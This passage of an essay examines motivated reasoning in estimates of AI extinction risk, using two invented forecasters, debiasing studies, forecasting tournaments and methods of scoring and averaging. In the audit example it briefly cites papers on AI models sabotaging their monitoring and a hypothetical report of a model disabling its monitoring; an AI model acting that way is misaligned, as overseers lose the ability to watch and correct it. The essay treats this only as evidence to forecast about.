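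| Optimism bias: thinking oneself less at risk than one's peers | A company thinks its own model is safer than its rivals' | Repeated, but partly a matter of statistics |

The last entry needs a qualification because most people really are at below-average risk of a rare misfortune. If a disease were going to strike one person in 20 and everyone knew who it would be, 19 out of 20 would correctly say that their risk was below average. The other findings are also open to some doubt. A meta-analysis can exaggerate an effect if researchers didn't publish studies that failed to find it, as seems to have happened with research on threats to people's sense of control. A bias found in experiments on other subjects also may not affect AI forecasts to the same degree.

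Most of these biases would make developers too optimistic, but someone who has staked their reputation on doom for ten years may also persist with a failing position. According to *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, people overestimate unlikely dangers when they write probabilities as ordinary percentages, because a number with many zeros after the decimal point looks absurd. In an experiment by Karger and others, seeing the odds of other rare events lowered people's estimates of AI risk almost a millionfold, which suggests that such habits can greatly affect estimates.

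### An audit at 20% and at 0.5%

Two invented forecasters show how the tests work. Nora works for an AI safety charity and puts p(doom) by 2100 at 20%. David is an engineer with shares in an AI company and puts it at 0.5%.

Nora and David begin by listing what they would lose if they changed their minds. Nora would lose her reason for doing her job, some of her friends and her reputation for having seen the danger early. David's shares might be worth much less if people came to agree with Nora, and he would have to ask himself whether his work was wrong. Nora now knows to watch how she treats reassuring evidence, and David knows to watch how he treats alarming evidence, though neither list is itself a sign of motivated reasoning.

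A colleague then gives Nora and David eight papers on whether AI models sabotage their monitoring, with the results removed. They score each paper's methods out of ten, then score them again a week later with the results restored. They also log their reading for a month and complete the other tests. Finally, they mark each other's records, since people notice bias more easily in others than in themselves. But people also see bias in others where there is none, so they have to point to specific entries.

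| Test | Nora (20%) | David (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in a method's score after seeing the result | Alarming result −0.1, reassuring result −1.5 (warning) | Alarming result −0.3, reassuring result −0.2 |
| Average time spent on a paper | Alarming 35 minutes, reassuring 40 | Alarming 50 minutes, reassuring 20 (possible warning) |
| New estimate if an evaluator does or doesn't report a model disabling its monitoring by the end of 2027 | 26% if it does, 16% if it doesn't | 0.5% if it does, 0.3% if it doesn't (warning) |
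| Estimate from what must go wrong, and from what must go right | 11% and 20% (warning) | 0.4% and 6% (warning) |
| Do opponents accept the summary of their case? | No (warning) | Yes |

Before seeing any results, Nora had written that a sound study and a flawed one each had an even chance of producing a reassuring result. By her own account, then, the results were not evidence about the quality of the methods. If the reassuring results had surprised her, she might have had an honest reason to think less of the methods behind them.

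David's extra half hour on alarming papers doesn't show motivated reasoning on its own, because someone whose estimate is 0.5% should find those papers more surprising. His notes are stronger evidence, because they show that he rejected three alarming papers for testing only one model but accepted two reassuring papers that had done the same.

Forecasters can check their advance commitments with simple arithmetic, because their possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to the present one. Nora thinks there is a 40% chance that an evaluator will make the report, so her average is 0.4 × 26% + 0.6 × 16%, or 20%, which matches her present estimate. David puts that chance at 30%, so his average is 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 0.3%, or 0.36%, which is below his present estimate of 0.5%. He has allowed good news to lower his estimate without allowing bad news to raise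 it. If good news should take him down to 0.3%, bad news should take him up to nearly 1%.

Nora and David both fail the comparison of parts. Nora thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will surpass humans this century, a 40% chance that it will then have dangerous goals and a 30% chance that people will then fail to stop it, which gives an 11% chance of catastrophe. She also lists three things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each a 93% chance if the earlier ones have gone right, which leaves a 20% chance of catastrophe. David's figures for what must go wrong are 80%, 5% and 10%, which give 0.4%. He gives each of the three things that must go right a 98% chance, which leaves a 6% chance of catastrophe. Each of them had settled on an overall estimate close to the figure from the list that suited them. The inconsistency could also be an innocent mistake, since few people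 think of writing 99.8% when 98% already sounds very safe.

Nora's summary said that sceptics don't believe AI will ever match human abilities. The sceptics who read it objected. Most sceptics in the eight-week collaboration would have objected too, because they expected AI to outperform humans at most mental work this century. Nora may simply not have read enough, but she can't have weighed the sceptics' argument if she didn't know what it was.

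A failed test shows that a forecaster has applied uneven standards, but not how far the estimate is off, so Nora shouldn't halve hers just because she failed three tests. She should go back to her original scores for the methods and reconsider the evidence she had dismissed. Suppose she then decides to count two independent reassuring papers, and thinks each result is 1.3 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is dangerous. Her estimate should fall from 20% to about 13%. If each result is only 1.02 times as likely, her estimate should stay above 19%.

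David may be able to make his commitments consistent without changing his present estimate of 0.5%. He could decide that bad news will raise it to about 1%, or give good news less weight. He should still reconsider the alarming papers he rejected and work out why his two lists differ fifteenfold. Even if he then passed every test, a wish could have shaped his starting estimate before he began keeping records.

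## Which corrections improve risk estimates?

Tests like Nora's and David's can reveal uneven standards, but making those standards consistent doesn't guarantee a more accurate estimate. To show that a correction works, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who don't, ideally on forecasts of real events. The corrections with the best such evidence reduce forecasting errors in general, but researchers have seldom tested them on motivated reasoning.

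### Training and teams

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Good Judgment Project, a university research team, competed in the first two years of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From September 2011 to April 2013, volunteers gave probabilities for 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and for confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already thinks. The researchers also randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, whose members shared information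 and criticised each other's reasoning.

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.9² + 0.9², or 1.62. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating the probability they believe.

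In the second year, untrained people working alone averaged 0.39 on forecasts made about halfway through the time a question was open. Trained people working alone averaged 0.36, untrained teams 0.32 and trained teams 0.28. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster would score 0.39 by giving 56% to the outcome that occurred, and 0.28 by giving it 63%. The researchers put the best 2% of the first year's forecasters, called superforecasters, in elite teams, and they averaged 0.19. Because they were chosen for their past accuracy, their score doesn't show how much working together helped them.

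Teams also received extra training in how to criticise forecasts constructively, which may explain part of their advantage. In the first year, people who worked alone but could see the distribution of others' forecasts did better than those who worked alone without seeing it, but worse than teams. Knowing other people's p(doom) estimates may likewise help less than discussing the reasons behind those estimates.

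Probably few of the volunteers had much at stake in Berlusconi's career. The training and teams probably helped mainly with ordinary mistakes, such as ignoring how rarely governments fall in a given month. They may help less when someone's job depends on the answer.

### One session against bias

Shorter courses target particular biases. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to play a computer game or watch a 30-minute video. Both taught them about three biases, including confirmation bias and the bias blind spot, but only the game gave them practice and personal feedback. Among the 243 people who finished the session, the game greatly reduced confirmation bias (*d* = 1.09, where 0.8 usually counts as large). Two months later, the effect was 0.58. The video's effect was 0.38 immediately afterward and 0.26 two months later.

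The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. The test also measured how people check a hypothesis, regardless of what they want to be true. For example, someone who suspects that honey made a cake turn out well should bake it again without honey, but many people choose to bake another one with honey, even though few have a motive to believe that honey helped.

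Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the game changes decisions when nobody mentions bias. Business students in Paris had to decide whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. The case was modelled on the Challenger space shuttle launch, and comparing two graphs showed that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold. Of the students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had played it, on average 18 days earlier.

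The training timetable, rather than a random draw, determined who had played. The trained students also did better on a separate reasoning test, but the difference in their decisions remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Most of the trained students still made the wrong choice.

The people most similar to AI forecasters in this research are national risk analysts, who estimate dangers such as floods, pandemics and nuclear accidents. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave 40 minutes of training to 71 analysts, more than half of those in one European country. The analysts showed less confirmation bias afterwards, both on questions about national risks and on other subjects. But the study again had no untrained group, and the researchers didn't check whether the analysts' risk estimates became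 more accurate.

Across many studies the benefit looks smaller. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. The average reduction in bias was 0.26 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen trained student would show less bias than an untrained one about 57% of the time. Every trial had weaknesses that might have distorted its result, and it is unclear whether the benefits last outside the classroom.

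### Considering the opposite

An older and simpler remedy addresses a bias closer to motivated reasoning. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments, one of which tested how people judge new evidence on social issues they already have opinions about. They told some participants to consider the opposite possibility, and gave others materials that made it more obvious. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. People who try to be fair may believe they already are, whereas considering the opposite gives them something specific to do. The reversal test that forecasters can give themselves works the same way.

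The experiment measured whether people treated evidence even-handedly, not whether their conclusions became more accurate. People can have honest reasons to doubt unwelcome evidence, so someone who tries too hard to consider the opposite might give a bad study more credit than it deserves.

### Accountability and payment

Having to justify an estimate can improve it, depending on the audience. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to well-informed people whose views they don't know. People who know their audience's views tend to shift towards them. An analyst at an AI safety charity usually knows what the director thinks about extinction, and an engineer at an AI company can guess what the chief executive wants to hear. Having to justify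 an estimate to these bosses could therefore make it worse.

Payment has a mixed record too. Morewedge and colleagues note that rewards have helped people exercise more and stop smoking, but that bias is common even in decisions worth billions of dollars. Citing Lerner and Tetlock, they add that stronger incentives can increase bias in people who don't know how they are biased, because they put more effort into the wrong correction. The Good Judgment Project paid its forecasters $150 to $250 a year for taking part, regardless of their accuracy. It rewarded accuracy only with status, by publishing the best scores on leader boards.

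The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they improve judgment in general. For someone worried mainly about motivated reasoning, considering the opposite would rank first.

| Remedy | What improved | Error tested |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting teams | Accuracy about real events | Forecasting errors of all kinds |
| Probability training | Accuracy about real events | Forecasting errors of all kinds |
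| One-session debiasing training | Test scores and one business decision | Mostly poor hypothesis testing |
| Considering the opposite | Even-handedness towards evidence | Favouring evidence for one's existing opinion |
| Accountability to an unknown audience | Self-critical thinking | Various errors, such as giving too much weight to early evidence |
| Payment | Habits such as exercise, with mixed effects on judgment | Mostly errors unrelated to wishes about the world |

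### Why nobody can score p(doom)

Scoring forecasts may be the strongest remedy because it exposes inaccurate forecasters whatever the cause of their errors. The Good Judgment Project scored everyone, so it couldn't measure how much scoring helps, but it needed the scores to identify its superforecasters and to show that training works.

This remedy fails for extinction. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 20% and another at 0.12%. If humanity survives, the first gets a Brier score of 0.08 and the second gets almost zero (lower is better). If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Anyone who cared only about their score would therefore do best to give a probability close to zero, whatever they believed. Survival wouldn't settle the dispute either, because the second forecaster considered it only about 1.25 times as likely as the first did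 (99.88% against 80%).

Researchers can instead score short-range forecasts and check whether the most accurate people agree about the long run. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows this because 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

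| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These results don't necessarily favour the pessimists, although the experts also had a much higher median p(doom) than the superforecasters. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. People who expect every technology to advance quickly would have forecast AI well but hydrogen badly. The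 four AI results also aren't independent, since the same general improvement in language models contributed to all of them.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules. One rule was to predict that nothing would change, and the other was to predict that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

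The correlations between accuracy and people's views on long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This gives little support to the claim that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk deserve more trust because of their record, or that experts' high estimates do because they came closer on AI. But 38 questions give only a rough measure of skill, and many of them weren't about AI, so skill may still matter for judging such risks. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

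### Scoring forecasters on what their peers will say

Researchers can score people on how well they predict other people's answers when nobody can check an answer against events in time. LEAP used a version of this method when it described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The organisers can score these predictions by asking the panel in 2030, even if people still disagree about how fast progress has been.

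The first version of the LEAP report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would call progress rapid. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 20% to call progress rapid even if it isn't. The forecaster's best prediction of the share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If a forecaster with the same expectations of the panel answered 23%, they would believe the chance of rapid progress was only about 4%.

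Some panelists probably answered the simpler question about probability by mistake, and one superforecaster admitted doing so. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording of its report but defended the question, arguing that a direct question about the speed of progress would be hard to score. It also said the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which titotal considers a fair point. To avoid the confusion, titotal suggests asking people directly for the probability and adding a separate question that can be scored.

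Even with perfect wording, this method can't remove a bias that a whole panel shares. Suppose owning AI shares has led most panelists to put p(doom) at 1%. A member who privately believes it is 10% but knows the others well will score best by predicting 1%. People can also misjudge their peers, as the effective altruists in AE Studio's survey did when they overestimated their community's interest in AI risk.

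### Averaging opposed camps

Averaging usually makes forecasts more accurate. In the persuasion tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, because people's errors partly cancelled out. But in the dispute over p(doom), an estimate between the two sides is not necessarily more accurate.

The combined estimate depends heavily on the averaging method. At the end of the eight-week collaboration on AI risk, the median estimate was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The ordinary average of these figures is about 10%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. Here the odds are 0.25 and 0.0012, so the geometric mean is 0.0173, or a probability of about 1.7%. Neither method explicitly favours one group, but the ordinary average gives an estimate about six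 times as high.

We should take the ordinary average of the two camps' estimates if one is right and we have no idea which. The geometric mean makes more sense if both camps read the same evidence and erred by similar amounts in opposite directions. But nobody knows whether their errors are similar in size, and both camps could be wrong in the same direction.

The methods also have different weaknesses. The geometric mean is sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, which most people have little feeling for. If the sceptics lowered their estimate from 0.12% to 0.012%, the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.5%, while the ordinary average would stay at about 10%. The median would be a sceptic's estimate with 12 sceptics and 10 concerned participants, and a concerned participant's if those numbers were reversed, so an organiser could unintentionally change the result by choosing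 whom to invite.

### Help from AI

Language models can help opponents find out what they disagree about. In Mellers, Yuan and colleagues' *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published in June 2026, two camps of psychologists disagreed about why people overestimate how many faces in a display belong to a minority. Language models extracted each camp's claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The psychologists improved the designs and ran two experiments. After they saw the results, the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

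The study didn't include a collaboration without AI for comparison, so the models may have added little. Most of the result may have come from the new data, and forecasters can't run an experiment on human extinction to get similar data. But a model could save time by sorting through hundreds of possible cruxes, a task that participants in the collaboration on AI risk had to do themselves.

Asking a chatbot for a second opinion is easier, but its answers on this subject aren't neutral. Researchers have found that language models give more optimistic answers than people do about human-level AI. Yet according to Kauk, the models' answers put existential risk from AI at 10%, twice the median answer of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Users therefore can't correct for a model's bias just by adding or subtracting a few points. A model's answers also aren't independent, because it learned from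 what people on both sides have written. Counting it as another forecaster would count some of those people twice.

A chatbot is probably more useful for raising objections to someone's view than for estimating the risk. An optimist could ask it for the strongest argument that AI will cause a catastrophe, and a pessimist for the strongest argument that it won't. The 1984 experiments used similar materials to make the opposite possibility more obvious. Research on conspiracy beliefs shows that chatbots can change minds, but those researchers already had good evidence that the beliefs were false. With AI risk, the user has to check each objection, because a persuasive chatbot could lead them away from the truth as easily as towards it.

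### Two short protocols

An individual forecaster could follow four steps:

1. Judge a study's methods before looking at its result, or ask how you would judge them if the result were the opposite. In the experiments by Lord and colleagues, considering the opposite worked better than trying to be fair.
2. Before you start, arrange to explain your reasoning to a well-informed person whose view of AI risk you don't know. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that this makes people more self-critical.
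3. Each year, make at least 25 forecasts about AI that will have answers within months, the number the Good Judgment Project required for payment. Compare your scores with what you would have got by assuming no change or a continuing trend, since those rules did at least as well as individuals in the persuasion tournament.
4. Use the scores to correct your view of how fast AI is progressing. Don't treat a good record as proof that your p(doom) is right, because accuracy and long-run views were unrelated in the tournament.

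An institution that collects estimates from many people could follow five:

1. Train forecasters in probability, with practice and feedback, and let them discuss their reasons in teams. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.
2. Choose at random who gets the training first, and compare their forecasts with those of people still waiting. This would avoid the main weaknesses of the studies of business students and risk analysts.
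3. Ask directly for each person's probability, and put any question about what their peers will say separately. LEAP's wording problem shows how easily people confuse the two.
4. Collect estimates before the discussion as well as after it, and publish the full range alongside any average. A single figure would hide the choice between 10% and 1.7%.
5. If a language model organises the arguments, have people from both camps correct its summary before anyone relies on it. In the study of minority faces, the psychologists revised what the models had drafted.

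Heerma van Voss and colleagues explain why it is better to reduce confirmation bias while people are forming an estimate than to adjust it later. The bias can push an estimate up or down, depending on what the analyst already believed, and outsiders often don't know which way or how far.

Adjusting a figure later also makes it easy to correct the same suspected bias twice. Suppose Nora has already lowered her p(doom) from 20% to 13% after her audit. A government adviser who doesn't know this, and who thinks people at safety charities exaggerate, reduces her odds by the same proportion and gets 8%. A journalist then makes the same adjustment a third time and reports 5%. If three people in turn doubled David's 0.5% because he owns AI shares, it would become 4%. Averaging the two forecasters' estimates to cancel out their biases is also a correction, so doing it after adjusting each figure would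 correct them twice. Forecasters should publish their original estimate alongside the revised one and say what they changed and why.
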